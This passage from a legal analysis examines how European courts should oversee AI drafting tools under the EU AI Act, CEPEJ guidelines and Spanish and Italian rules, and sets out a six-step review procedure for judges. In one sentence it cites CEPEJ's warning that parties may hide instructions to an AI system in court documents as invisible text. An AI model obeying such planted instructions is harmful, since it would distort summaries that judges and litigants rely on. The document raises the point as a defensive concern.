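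That standard exists as a draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The table of contents DIN provides lists separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs, and on moving to a safe state. Another clause covers testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the wording of Article 14. The clauses on awareness and testing fit on a single page, while those on biometric identification take up about three.

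The draft standard divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. None of these clearly covers a judge who approves each draft before it takes effect, although retrospective review may include it. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard is intended primarily for organisations that supply AI systems or put them into service, and is not specific to any sector (*AI trustworthiness framework*). It is therefore poorly suited to setting out the duties that Laux and Ruschemeier want deployers to share, and courts should not expect it to specify how many drafts a judge can reasonably review per day.

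The standards bodies have also shortened their procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a standard can skip the formal vote if the consultation has a positive outcome. Comments from the consultation are then left for the next version. If this applies to the oversight draft, the published standard may still contain a gap that a court administration pointed out in autumn 2026. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for the Commission to make the development of these standards more open.

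After the standard is published, the Commission still has to review it before citing it in the Official Journal. The duties for court tools begin in December 2027. A court that buys a drafting tool before then can write the five abilities into the contract and have the supplier demonstrate them on realistic files, including one with a handwritten letter.

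## Who in the court should do the overseeing

Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what a person overseeing a high-risk tool must be able to do, but not who that person should be. Under Article 26, the deployer, usually the court, makes that choice. It can rely on the judges who work with the tool, set up a separate body, or arrange the work so that judges have less software to oversee. The choice matters when a tool is faulty, because a judge can reject a bad draft in one case but usually can't switch the tool off for everybody. An administrator may be able to do that, but shouldn't decide the case.

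### The court's duties as deployer

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to assign oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A court that sets up a committee must therefore still name the members who are responsible. The court is otherwise free to organise its own staff.

The training requirement in Article 26 is stricter than the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which a decent course would probably satisfy. An overseer who has taken the course but still does not know that the drafting tool skips handwritten letters lacks the necessary training, and the court has probably breached Article 26 even if the course was good.

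The court also has to:

- use the system according to its instructions, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend it and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority;
- report serious incidents immediately, including breaches of EU law meant to protect fundamental rights;
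- keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other EU or national law sets a different period;
- register its use of the system in the EU database, and not use a system that the provider has failed to register;
- inform staff and their representatives before introducing the system at work.

Six months is short for a court because an appeal can easily last longer. A party who wants to show that the judge signed a draft after forty seconds may find that the court has lawfully deleted the logs. Courts could avoid this by keeping them until the deadline for appeal has passed or the appeal has ended, though data protection law still requires some limit.

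The European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (ENCJ, 2026) describes three ways of running court IT in an interim report: the justice ministry runs it, the judiciary runs it through a council or similar body, or the state creates an independent institution in which judges hold the majority. Where a ministry runs the software, either the ministry or the court could be the deployer, and each might assume that the other has appointed the overseers. The ministry may also control whether a function stays on. In 2018, the Italian justice ministry switched off a function that judges wanted. An overseer in such a system may need the ministry's help to switch off an unwanted function, so the ministry and the court should agree in writing who can suspend a tool and how quickly.

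Before first using a high-risk tool, a court must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. It has to describe:

1. the court processes in which it will use the tool;
2. how long and how often it will use it;
3. the groups of people the tool is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to them;
5. how human oversight will work;
6. what the court will do if a risk materialises, including its internal governance and complaint procedures.

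The court sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when any of these points changes. The fifth point requires the court to settle its oversight arrangements before it starts using the tool. The court could write only that "the judge reviews every draft", but it would be more useful to state how many drafts each judge will receive per day, who collects error reports, and who can suspend the tool.

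Carnat's *Automation as Delegation of Power* observes that the Act arguably follows the logic of product safety law, whereas courts have to respect constitutional principles such as judicial independence and the duty to give reasons. Carnat finds those principles hard to translate into steps that someone installing software can follow. The impact assessment is one of the few places where a court has to attempt that translation.

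### Who supervises the court

Market surveillance authorities enforce the Act. For high-risk tools in the administration of justice, Article 74(8) requires member states to choose the data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions of independence. A department of the justice ministry would not qualify. The article also bars supervision from affecting the independence of judicial authorities or interfering with their activities "when acting in their judicial capacity".

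The GDPR bars data protection authorities from supervising courts' judicial work at all. The AI Act allows an authority to supervise a court's AI tool, as long as it does not supervise the judging. The authority could therefore ask a court whom it appointed as overseers, what training they received, and whether it kept the logs and completed the impact assessment. It could not ask a judge to explain why they accepted a particular draft, or order the court to reopen the case. The authority has more freedom to supervise the tool's provider, because a software company has no judicial independence to protect.

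Some requests are harder to classify as administrative or judicial. If the logs show that judges in one court sign drafts after a minute on average, the authority might conclude that the court gave its overseers too little support, which is an administrative failing. The court might answer that the time a judge spends on a file is part of judging. The Court of Justice read "judicial capacity" broadly in the Dutch case about journalists' access to documents, and the same reading here would favour the court. An order to suspend the tool is easier to defend, because judges can decide cases without it.

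Member states also decide how far authorities may fine public bodies. A court that fails to appoint overseers could be fined in one country but might only receive a letter in another. Because outside supervision is this limited, oversight depends largely on the court's own arrangements.

### The judge who uses the tool

The judge is the obvious choice. Judges already have the authority to reject a draft and the duty to decide. They also have the file and can examine a pending case without threatening anyone's independence. CEPEJ's guidelines on generative AI give them "ultimate and exclusive responsibility" for judicial decisions, whatever technology they use. AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, which describes a Dutch research project, explains that because people and software have different strengths and limits, having a professional review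 the output seems an intuitive way to get the best of both.

In individual cases, the judge has to do the overseeing. Someone must compare the draft with the file before the decision takes effect, and only the judge is entitled to decide what follows from the comparison.

Judges are much less well placed to oversee the tool as a whole, because a fault that affects many files may look to each judge like one odd draft. If the tool overlooks the counterclaim in one file out of fifty, a judge who receives ten drafts a week will see the fault about once every five weeks. Twenty such judges will together see it about four times a week, but only someone who collects their reports would notice the pattern.

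*Judges-in-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) examined judges' professional responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases, and found that overseeing high-risk decision support systems is too big a task for judges alone. One relevant bias is selective adherence, the tendency to follow a system's advice when it agrees with what one already believes. A judge who suspects that tenants invent heating faults may accept every draft that rejects such a defence and check the others line by line. That judge would still look like a careful overseer, because they would override quite a few drafts.

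The Act may ask too much of overseers. Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that the Act presumes "almost superhuman capacities" because it gives the same people every task in Article 14, from detecting faults to stopping the system. It warns that oversight becomes meaningless when people cannot, or will not, assess a complex system critically. In a court, the person with all these tasks must also hold hearings and write judgments.

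### A body that oversees the tool

Banks would keep judges involved in oversight, but in a different way. The proposal is meant to satisfy the Act and to protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably than review by the individual user.

*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026), a paper from Tilburg University, proposes a dedicated oversight body that combines human design with human review. It questions whether judges have the capacities that the Act expects of overseers, and argues that they should not bear the responsibility alone because they may lack full control over the systems. It also raises the criticism that human oversight can legitimise indiscriminate use of AI in the public sector, since a ministry can justify almost any tool by pointing to the person who reviews it.

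Such a body might consist of three judges, a senior clerk and someone who understands the software. It could decide which sources the tool searches, which documents it must display and whether an update may go live. Once the tool is in use, the body could compare a monthly sample of drafts with the case files, collect error reports from judges and suspend the tool. To satisfy Article 26 of the AI Act, the court would name the members as overseers and give them enough time away from their other duties.

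A stricter version would require the court, before buying a tool, to publish a written justification for using it at all, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain approval after public review. The court could then no longer simply assert that a judge stays in the loop. However, it might write an elaborate justification for a tool it had already decided to buy.

An oversight body finds most faults after judgments have been issued, too late to protect the litigants in those cases. Judges may also check the software's output less carefully if they believe a committee has approved the software. A small court could not staff such a body, so it would often have to be regional or national, further from the people who notice the errors. No court has yet tried this arrangement under the Act's duties, so the case for it rests mainly on argument.

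### Dividing the work instead

Some critics think that a judge should not supervise AI within a task at all. They believe that combining a judge and AI in one task can do more harm than openly handing the task to the AI.

People who oversee software tend to assume that it reasons as they do, so they miss mistakes that no person would make. They are worst at spotting errors in tasks they do badly themselves, which are often the tasks they most want help with. Their attention fades as the system appears more capable, especially if they are also doing other work, and they lose skills they no longer practise. Eventually the judge approves whatever the software proposes, and takes the blame if the result is wrong. The court has then delegated the decision without a law that permits it, and nobody has demanded the testing that an openly automated system would need, because everyone believes a judge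 is in control.

Carnat shares the concern about hidden delegation. The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in 2008 that automated systems amount to de facto delegations of rulemaking power, and Carnat thinks generative AI has made the problem more pressing. Language models can invent material in fluent prose, and their conversational manner encourages people to credit them with expertise, so each problem makes the other more dangerous.

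The critics propose splitting judging into smaller tasks and giving each one to either the software or the judge. Software could handle filing, formatting, transcription and anonymisation, once the court has established that it does them well. The judge would find the facts and apply the law. Where their contributions can't be separated, as with a draft judgment, someone would have to decide openly whether the software or the judge does the task, even if that means prohibiting AI for it.

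The critics' argument rests partly on the claim that language models only reproduce patterns from individual cases and cannot apply a general rule to new facts. Models have improved too much for a court to base its oversight on that assumption. The critics' stronger argument is that a judge must actually do the reasoning set out in the judgment. More capable software does not refute this argument, because it concerns what a judicial decision is.

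The points about attention, skill and blame also hold when the software is good, and better software probably makes the first two problems worse. A judge who finds a mistake in every fifth draft will keep checking, while one who finds a mistake in every five hundredth will soon stop, even though that mistake still matters to the litigant. Much of the research comes from flying, driving and medical diagnosis, so applying it to judges is an inference, though a reasonable one.

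The claim that judges end up following whatever the system proposes has less support. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on AI in pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions and report that AI has had a modest effect or none on what judges decide. But the usual tool in those settings produces a risk score, which a judge can ignore without extra work, whereas a judge who ignores a finished draft has to write the judgment themselves.

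Dividing the work between judges and software is also difficult. Carnat cites a study of judges in Shenzhen, China, who reach a decision, have a language model write the reasons for it, and then revise those reasons. But judges sometimes discover while writing that their reasons do not hold, and a judge who only revises fluent text is less likely to discover this. Dividing the work does not remove the need for oversight either. If a tool transcribes every hearing on its own, someone still has to check whether it mishears certain accents.

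Before introducing a tool, a court can use the comparison with open delegation to ask whether it would let the tool do the task with no judge involved. It might agree to this for removing names from published judgments, after testing. It will not agree to it for drafting judgments, so it needs evidence that its judges catch the errors it is worried about.

The three answers are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Judges have to oversee the output in their own cases, because nobody else may. A body should oversee the tool, because faults show up across cases and someone must be able to stop the tool. Each task the court can safely separate from judging leaves judges with fewer outputs to check.

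### Keeping an oversight body from pressing on judges

An oversight body could itself threaten judicial independence. It would have access to logs that show which judges reject drafts and how long each spends on a file. If its members also had a say in promotions, a judge might accept more drafts to look efficient, or reject a few to look careful.

CEPEJ's guidelines rule out direct or indirect pressure on judges to follow an AI system's output. The output never binds judges, they do not have to use it, and they do not have to give specific reasons for departing from it. They should be able to opt out of receiving suggestions. The guidelines also recommend that procedural law determine in advance when a system is used, so that judges do not have to activate it themselves. This is difficult to reconcile with those freedoms unless the law decides in which kinds of case the system is available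 and the judge can still close it.

A court can build these protections into the body's rules:

- It examines the tool's performance, using figures that do not identify individual judges.
- It samples only closed cases.
- Its members have no role in appointments, promotions or discipline.
- Judges form the majority, and their colleagues choose them.
- It may suspend a tool but may never require anyone to use one.

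If the figures suggest that judges are approving drafts too quickly, the body can reduce the number of drafts or withdraw the tool. Suspicions about a particular judge should go through the ordinary disciplinary procedure, which has its own safeguards. In a court with three judges, people will soon work out which judge the anonymous figures describe, which is another reason to set up the body at regional level.

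Pressure can also come from whoever funds the courts. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on AI, notes that the executive usually controls court funding, and insists that the option of using AI must not become an obligation. In Germany, the federal government supports the states' court AI projects with funding and technical help, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*. This support runs until December 2026, and a programme with three more years of funding is due to follow. A court might hesitate to suspend a tool bought with such a grant, particularly when it is about to apply for another.

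The ENCJ would give judicial councils a veto over the design, approval and introduction of court software. It also wants logs that nobody can erase and that the judiciary can access, and it wants the judiciary to have a say in approving administrators who can see large amounts of data. It acknowledges that each way of running court IT has drawbacks. Ministries have direct access to public money but may interfere or respond slowly. Judiciaries are more independent but may lack funds and technical staff. An independent institution can build up expertise but may become isolated from the courts.

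ENCJ's preference is unsurprising, because it represents the councils that would gain these powers. But councils are not always independent of government, and ENCJ expelled Poland's council in 2021 because it was not. A veto protects judges only if the council that holds it is independent. Access to the logs raises a similar concern, because "judicial access" could mean access for the court president who assesses the judges.

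### Introducing a tool in stages

CEPEJ recommends that courts introduce generative AI gradually, starting with support tasks and moving towards judicial work only if earlier stages go well. Its guidelines set out a preparatory phase and three further phases. They list many of the necessary checks but seldom specify who should do them. The last two columns of the table combine CEPEJ's checks with the division of oversight proposed above.

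| Phase | What the tool does | What the judge oversees | What the oversight body oversees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Nothing yet | Nothing yet; judges and staff receive basic training | The court's readiness and its safety protocols |
| First | Extracts names, dates and amounts; fills in templates; answers simple procedural questions; transcribes hearings afterwards; helps allocate cases | The transcript of the judge's own hearing | Extraction errors, allocation criteria, workload and user satisfaction |
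| Second | Produces minutes, indexes and chronologies; identifies disputed issues; helps draft routine orders | Each order, chronology and list of issues, compared with the file | Bias, patterns of use, and results with and without the tool |
| Third | Suggests case law; summarises documents; outlines points of agreement; finally, proposes drafts in highly standardised procedures | Every legal and factual determination, and each output before it takes effect | Approval of each sub-phase, and the decision to withdraw the tool |

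The third phase has three sub-phases, and proposed drafts come only in the last. A court may not enter the third phase without a positive evaluation of the earlier phases.

These phases do not match the AI Act's categories. The second phase already includes identifying disputed issues and helping to draft orders, which the European Commission's draft guidelines would probably treat as high-risk. Once the Act's duties apply, a court should therefore have its Article 26 overseers and its impact assessment in place before the second phase, rather than waiting until the tool proposes whole judgments.

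CEPEJ also suggests comparing efficiency with and without the tool during the second phase. If a court measures only speed, a judge who signs sixty drafts unread will look more productive than one who reads ten files. The comparison should also cover errors, such as how often judges with and without the tool missed an important document.

The pilots should cover payment orders, claims for fixed amounts, small claims, standardised administrative fines and employment claims for undisputed sums, and all the evidence should be in documents. These are sensible starting points because a reviewer can check a draft against an invoice or a payslip fairly quickly. But tools that draft payment orders still count as high-risk under the Commission's draft. Good results in these cases would also be little evidence of how the tool handles conflicting witnesses.

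For the third phase, CEPEJ requires clearly defined rollback protocols, which are plans for returning to the previous way of working. A court would do well to write one before the first pilot and to include a trigger for rollback, such as two overlooked documents in a sample of a hundred files. Even with a protocol, a court may be unable to go back if it has cut its clerks or if its newer judges have never written a payment order without the tool. Having judges decide some cases without the tool each month would preserve the skill and let the oversight body compare the tool's drafts with the judges' own decisions.

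Some cases should stay out of the sequence. CEPEJ requires full human judicial intervention, and limits generative AI to technical support, where a matter affects fundamental rights, involves children or people who lack legal capacity, or could deprive someone of their liberty. "Affecting fundamental rights" could cover many cases, including evictions, since the European Convention on Human Rights protects the home. A landlord's claim for €4,200 in unpaid rent might therefore qualify for a pilot even though the request to evict the same tenant would not. Both may depend on whether the tenant reported broken heating, so the court should keep the whole case out of the pilot.

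## How a judge should work with an AI output

An oversight body can suspend a faulty tool, but only the judge can check the draft in a pending case before signing it. Several European texts now regulate that check, and most require more than a signature. None sets out the order in which a judge should work, and only one deals with the time the work takes.

### What CEPEJ expects of judges

Under CEPEJ's 2025 guidelines on generative AI, judges may not delegate the decision, the legal reasoning or the weighing of evidence. Software may do only auxiliary or preparatory work. For example, it may list the documents that mention a payment, but the judge decides whether a disputed receipt is genuine.

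The guidelines ban judges from delegating legal reasoning to AI, but they also allow drafting tools in highly standardised procedures. A draft judgment from such a tool contains legal reasoning that the judge did not produce. The two rules are compatible only if the judge works through that reasoning and is ready to reject it.

Under the guidelines, judges should "thoroughly review all AI-generated outputs" before using them in a decision, with no exception for short or routine ones. They should also fully understand the system's limitations, a standard most developers could not claim to meet. The training the guidelines describe is more realistic. It covers where a tool tends to fail and which questions it cannot usefully answer.

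Some questions should stay with the judge from the start, including new interpretations of the law, recent legislation and compliance with the constitution or treaties. CEPEJ argues this partly from the weaknesses of current models, an argument that becomes weaker as models improve. It also argues that questions about constitutions and treaties affect how citizens have chosen to govern themselves, so people should answer them even if software could do it well.

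The guidelines leave judges free to reject outputs or opt out of receiving them. They also expect judges to be critical, and even to dissent from some of the tool's proposals. They warn of a "bubble effect", in which a judge impressed by a tool stops consulting case-law databases and the underlying documents. This can easily happen with a good tool, because checking the file feels like a waste of time after many accurate summaries.

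CEPEJ proposes training as the remedy. Routinely opening the original documents is probably safer, because it does not depend on the judge becoming suspicious first.

The guidelines also state that designers should not prioritise making a model as persuasive as possible, and they cite a randomised trial on how persuasive language models are in conversation. A judge cannot tell from a draft whether the model's designers followed this advice. Fluent prose can persuade even if nobody intended it to, so a judge has a reason to read the case file before the draft.

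### Who decides when the tool is used

Under paragraph 43 of the guidelines, procedural law determines when courts use a system, and judges need not activate it. That rule is hard to reconcile with these freedoms or with paragraph 46, under which judges should develop their own criteria for when generative AI is appropriate.

There is a good case for paragraph 43. If each judge chooses freely, one may start from the case file and another from an AI draft, and a tenant cannot predict which their judge will do. A rule in procedural law is public and applies to everyone. It also stops judges from using the tool only when they expect it to support them.

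The drawback is that a draft is already there when the judge opens the case. The judge has to act to avoid it, and busy people seldom change a default.

The wording of the guidelines favours the judge's freedom. Paragraph 43 uses "should" and is in the part on training, while paragraph 58, which rules out mandatory use, uses "shall" and is in the part on judicial independence. A court can respect both by keeping the draft closed until the judge asks for it. Spanish law is stricter and does not allow the system to generate a draft unless the user wants one. A Spanish court therefore cannot follow paragraph 43 literally, because the statute takes precedence over the non-binding guidelines.

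### The EU's own courts, Spain and Italy

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) adopted its *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Charter* (2026) for its own members and staff on 26 January 2026. Under the Charter, people remain in full control of judicial procedures and AI systems take no decisions. Users must check the accuracy and completeness of outputs "in each case" and report errors and "even simple doubts". The individual is accountable for the final product and cannot shift that accountability to the software. Anyone who shares unverified AI text with a colleague must label it.

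The requirement of completeness matters because a judge can confirm every sentence in a draft and still miss a document that it ignores. The CJEU also warns that over-reliance on AI could freeze the development of case law and favour certain legal cultures. Checking a single case would not reveal this risk, because a tool that learned mainly from the decisions of a few countries might keep proposing their solutions, each of them defensible.

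Spain's Royal Decree-Law 6/2023 regulates AI drafts (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023). Article 56 allows full automation of steps that need no legal interpretation, such as numbering pages or declaring a judgment final. Article 57 covers "assisted" steps, in which the system drafts all or part of a complex document. The system may produce a draft only if the user wants one, and the user must be able to change any or all of it freely. The draft becomes a ruling only when the competent person validates the final text and signs it as the law requires.

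Article 57 protects the judge's power to change a draft, but it does not define validation or require the judge to examine the draft. A judge who clicks "validate" and signs a draft without reading it has arguably met all of the article's express requirements.

In Spain, the General Council of the Judiciary's (CGPJ) *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) requires human control to be "real, conscious and effective". The judge must review every AI draft personally, completely and critically. Judges may use only tools that the justice authorities or the council provide, except when studying public sources, and they may never enter case data into other tools. A breach can lead to liability under the law on the judiciary.

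The council's instruction is less convincing where it declares that AI drafts for judicial work never count as automated decisions. Under the GDPR, that depends on what the judge does with the draft, as the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores suggests. If a judge signs a draft unread, it could count as an automated decision despite the instruction.

Article 15 of Italy's Law 132/2025 (official text hosted by the Procura generale di Perugia, a public prosecutor's office) reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing measures. This implies that the judge must do more than sign an AI output, because a judge who has not looked at the evidence has hardly assessed it. But the article does not describe a review or set a penalty for skipping one. Galgani (2026), in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all’IA nel cd. “dominio Giustizia”*,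 sees the law as part of a transition still marked by deep uncertainty about interpretation and application.

Until the EU AI Act is fully implemented, the Italian justice ministry authorises the AI systems that ordinary courts use. The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which has probably extended this arrangement.

Italy's judicial council, the CSM, gives detailed guidance in its recommendations of 8 October 2025, reproduced in AmbienteDiritto's *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025). The CSM recommends that judges always check that they could reach the tool's conclusion themselves. It accepts that individual judges cannot realistically examine the algorithms, so they should concentrate on whether the output is relevant to the case, legally coherent, reproducible from official sources and free of significant errors.

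| Rules | Who they address | What the judge has to do | More than a signature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEPEJ's guidelines | Courts in the Council of Europe's member states, as guidance | Thoroughly review every output | Yes |
| CJEU's charter | The EU's own courts | Check accuracy and completeness in each case | Yes |
| Royal Decree-Law 6/2023 | Spanish courts | Validate and sign the final text | Not expressly |
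| CGPJ's instruction | Spanish judges | Review each draft personally, completely and critically | Yes, and a breach can bring sanctions |
| Law 132/2025, Article 15 | Italian judges | Take every decision on law, facts and evidence | By implication |
| CSM recommendations | Italian judges, as guidance | Be able to reproduce the conclusion independently | Yes |

### Six steps, in order

The following sequence of steps is a proposal for applying these rules. The example is a payment order, which a creditor can usually obtain without the court first hearing the debtor. A phone company claims €480 from a former customer, made up of €300 in unpaid bills and a €180 fee for leaving before the minimum term ended. An AI tool has drafted an order for the full amount.

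**1. The judge forms a provisional view.** Before opening the draft, the judge reads the claim and the main documents and notes what the company has to show: a contract, unpaid bills and a departure before the end of the minimum term. A judge who begins with the draft is likely to ask only whether it seems plausible. *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, a bulletin from a Spanish judges' association, discusses how assistance can turn into delegation without anyone noticing (Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano, 2026). It proposes that judicial independence should include "cognitive independence", meaning that judges can actually form their own view.

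This step takes much of the time the tool was supposed to save. It can also make a judge stubborn, because people tend to accept advice that matches what they already believe. The judge can reduce that risk by noting questions instead of an answer.

**2. The judge should read the whole output.** A judge who does so can catch a wrong name, a contradiction, or a result that does not follow from the reasons. This takes little time for a short order and much more for a forty-page judgment.

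If a judge or clerk got the text by questioning a chatbot, the judge should read the question too. The CSM recommendations reproduced in AmbienteDiritto warn that models can give answers that please the user and can answer the same question differently. Unlike "Is the fee due?", the question "Why is the fee due?" assumes that the fee is due and invites reasons for it.

**3. Check the sources and the original documents.** The judge has to open each decision the draft cites, confirm that it is the right one and read the paragraph on which the draft relies. Finding the case number in a database is not enough, because false citations can use real case numbers. *Lawyer barred from European court over 'numerous' errors in submissions* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that a lawyer before the European Court of Human Rights cited cases that did not exist and "fictitious" paragraphs in real judgments.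 *Spanish lawyer facing possible sanctions after court finds 24 fake AI-generated citations* (Zamora, 2026) describes an appeal that included invented quotations and case numbers belonging to unrelated matters.

The judge also has to check the citations after the last machine edit. InternetUA's *ChatGPT вигадав судові рішення, а адвокат подав їх до суду* (2026) reports that a lawyer in Connecticut said they had checked their citations before pasting the text into ChatGPT to improve it. ChatGPT then added some citations and altered others. Law students at Yale found the false ones, and the state's supreme court sanctioned the lawyer. A judge who uses AI only to polish the style could make the same mistake.

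The judge needs to check facts the same way, in the phone case by comparing the customer's name, the amounts and the dates with the bills and the contract. CEPEJ also warns that parties may hide instructions to an AI system in their documents, for instance as invisible text. A judge who reads the document directly may not see the hidden text either, but avoids relying on a summary that the hidden text may have distorted.

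At three minutes per citation, this check takes 72 minutes for an appeal with 24 citations. A tool that links each statement to its source saves some of that time, but the judge still has to read the source.

**4. Look for what the draft leaves out.** The judge now goes through the list of documents in the file and the parties' arguments, and marks those that the draft deals with. In the phone case, page seven of the contract sets a minimum term of twelve months, and the customer left after fourteen, so the €180 fee was never due. The draft does not mention the term, so checking its statements one by one would not have revealed the problem.

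Finding omissions is the hardest step to do quickly, because nothing on the screen marks them. The notes from the first step help, since one of the questions was whether the customer left too early. The judge could also ask the tool for the best argument against its own draft. That takes seconds, but the tool may overlook the same page again.

**5. The judge decides.** The judge compares the result with the provisional view. If they differ, the judge should go back to the documents, because rereading the draft would only present the same argument again. In this example, the judge orders the customer to pay €300.

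Italy's council expects a judge to adopt an output or depart from it "with reasons", whereas CEPEJ rules out any duty to justify the departure itself. The two are compatible if the Italian wording means only that the decision must have reasons, as judicial decisions normally do. Making the decision adds little time when the draft is right, but a judge who changes the result may have to rewrite the reasons.

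**6. The judge should record the review.** A short note is enough, such as "Contract and bills checked; minimum term had ended; fee refused." It shows that the judge considered this case, and it helps if an appeal court or an oversight body later asks what happened. The judge should write one whether or not the draft was right, because requiring a note only for rejections would discourage judges from rejecting drafts. The note takes about half a minute. It is separate from anything the court must tell the parties about its use of AI.

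### Sixty drafts in four hours

Moreau, the judge who signed a rent order after one minute, now wants to review drafts properly. The court has scheduled sixty payment-order drafts for a four-hour session, which leaves four minutes per draft. The table compares a full review of a simple file with one that fits in four minutes. The times are invented for illustration, and a court should measure its own.

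| Step | Full review | Four-minute review | What Moreau drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional view | 2 min | 1 min 30 s, on the claim and the bill | Reading the contract |
| Reading the draft | 1 min | 45 s | Standard passages |
| Sources and originals | 3 min | 1 min, on name, total and due date | Interest and legal references |
| Omissions | 2 min | 30 s, on documents the tool could not process | Opening the other attachments |
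| Decision | 30 s | 10 s | Going back to the file |
| Record | 30 s | 5 s, for a tick | The written note |
| **Total** | **9 min** | **4 min** | |

In four minutes, Moreau can catch a wrong debtor or a wrong total and see whether the tool failed to process a document. Moreau will not catch the phone company's fee, because the bill and the draft both show €480 and the error is visible only in the contract. The customer, who has not yet been heard by the court, would have to notice it and object. Skipping the contract is therefore the most harmful cut in the table.

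Even four minutes assumes that no file causes trouble. If six files take twelve minutes each, the other 54 get just over three.

Moreau could instead give every file three minutes and spend the remaining hour on ten risky ones, for a total of nine minutes each. These might be the files with consumer contracts, added fees or unprocessed documents. This would probably find more errors than treating all sixty alike, but fifty drafts would still not get the complete review that the CGPJ's instruction requires. Spanish law also does not allow the court to treat any of those fifty as an automated step if the order requires legal interpretation, as an order on a disputed type of fee would.

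A full review of sixty files takes nine hours, so Moreau can finish 26 in the session. Moreau could finish more if the court required creditors to submit amounts and dates in a fixed form and a clerk arranged the documents next to the draft. If this cut the full review to six minutes per file, Moreau could finish 40.

If the same order takes 12 minutes without the tool, Moreau could write 20 in four hours, or properly review 26 with the tool. That is a useful gain, but the schedule assumes 60, and most of that increase would come from leaving out checks.

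The CSM recommendations in AmbienteDiritto are the only ones of these texts that address the problem directly. They recommend using AI mainly to free up time for deciding, not only to raise productivity. Judges can stay critical only if they have time to check results and can resist the temptation to prioritise output. But the recommendations do not set a maximum number of files. A judge who cannot change the schedule can at least tell the court president in writing which checks it leaves no time for, so that there is a record that the court knew if something later goes wrong.

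### Rulings with unchecked AI text

Disciplinary cases against judges are still rare, and the best-known European case is from Spain. A provincial court judge put case material into ChatGPT, used the tool to draft a ruling and left queries and answers in the final text. According to The Portugal Post's *European Courts Draw Hard Line* (2026), the judge had presented the draft to the rest of the panel as his or her own analysis. The OECD's incident monitor lists the case in an entry dated 27 April 2026, *Spanish Judge Fined for Using ChatGPT to Draft Judicial Sentence*.

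The disciplinary official proposed a fifteen-day suspension and a €501 fine for the judge. According to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT*, the official argued that the judge had evaded the duty to judge. The public prosecutor's office wanted no sanction. The disciplinary commission decided by majority to fine the judge €1,000 for disclosing case information outside official channels. It accepted that the judge had used ChatGPT as an aid, not a substitute.

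The second step failed most obviously, because anyone who read the whole final text would have found the queries. It is less clear whether the judge checked the facts and the law. The fine does not settle this, because a judge who disclosed the same data but reviewed the draft perfectly could have received the same penalty. Under the CJEU's rule on labelling unverified text, the other judges on the panel would have known to check the draft more closely.

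The third step failed in Portugal. The Portugal Post reports that the president of the Supreme Court confirmed disciplinary proceedings for gross negligence against judges whose rulings cited nonexistent precedents and the wrong statutory provisions. Opening each source would have exposed both kinds of error. Portugal's judicial council responded with recommendations stressing that judges alone are responsible for their decisions.

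American federal judges have admitted that their staff used AI to draft orders that turned out to be full of errors. Neither the staff nor the judges who issued the orders checked the text well enough. A judge may read a draft less closely if they assume a clerk wrote and checked it than if they know it came from software. Clerks should therefore tell the judge when they have used AI and which sources they have opened.

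Disciplining the judge does not correct the ruling, and neither would compensation from the state, which CEPEJ wants to be liable for harm caused by generative AI in the courts. El Derecho's *Uso indebido de la IA en resoluciones judiciales y actos procesales*, a Spanish legal forum from November 2026, discusses the lack of a clear procedural framework for such cases. A party can appeal, but needs to know or suspect that something went wrong. The Spanish case came to light because the judge forgot to delete the queries, without which the parties would have seen an ordinary ruling.

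## What litigants must be told and how they can object

A litigant can challenge a judge's use of AI only if they know about it. The parties in the Spanish ChatGPT case found out because the judge forgot to delete the queries. CEPEJ's Charter includes litigants among the users who stay in control and gives them rights of their own. Binding law will secure some of these rights from December 2027, but it gives litigants no general right to refuse AI processing.

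### What the Charter promises

CEPEJ wants litigants to be told, in clear language, whether a tool's solution binds them, what other options they have, and that they have the right to legal advice and to go to court. This matters most in online dispute resolution. If a separating couple mistake a program's suggested terms for a ruling, one of them may give up more than the law requires.

Litigants must be told of any AI processing "before or during a judicial process". They may object to it, so that a court hears the case directly within the meaning of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

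This right to object can be read narrowly or broadly. Read narrowly, it lets a litigant whose dispute went through software first insist on a judge, but it gives nothing to someone who already has one. Read broadly, it also lets the litigant require the judge to work without the drafting tool. The word "during" supports the broad reading, but the right's stated purpose is to let litigants reach a court, which supports the narrow one.

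CEPEJ's 2025 guidelines on generative AI lean towards the narrow reading. CEPEJ calls for "meaningful access to a human judge" and a ban on fully automated decisions, but gives only judges the right to opt out of AI suggestions. The guidelines do not repeat the litigant's right to object.

### Notice under the AI Act

The main duty to inform litigants is in paragraph 11 of *Article 26*, published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. Deployers of high-risk systems that make decisions about natural persons, or assist in making them, must tell those persons that they are subject to the system. The duty therefore covers a drafting tool even if the judge checks everything it produces.

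However, a one-sentence notice would probably satisfy the paragraph, which does not require the court to explain what the tool does or whether its output is binding. The paragraph also sets no deadline, so a court might put the notice on the last page of the judgment, when it is too late for the litigant to ask for anything different.

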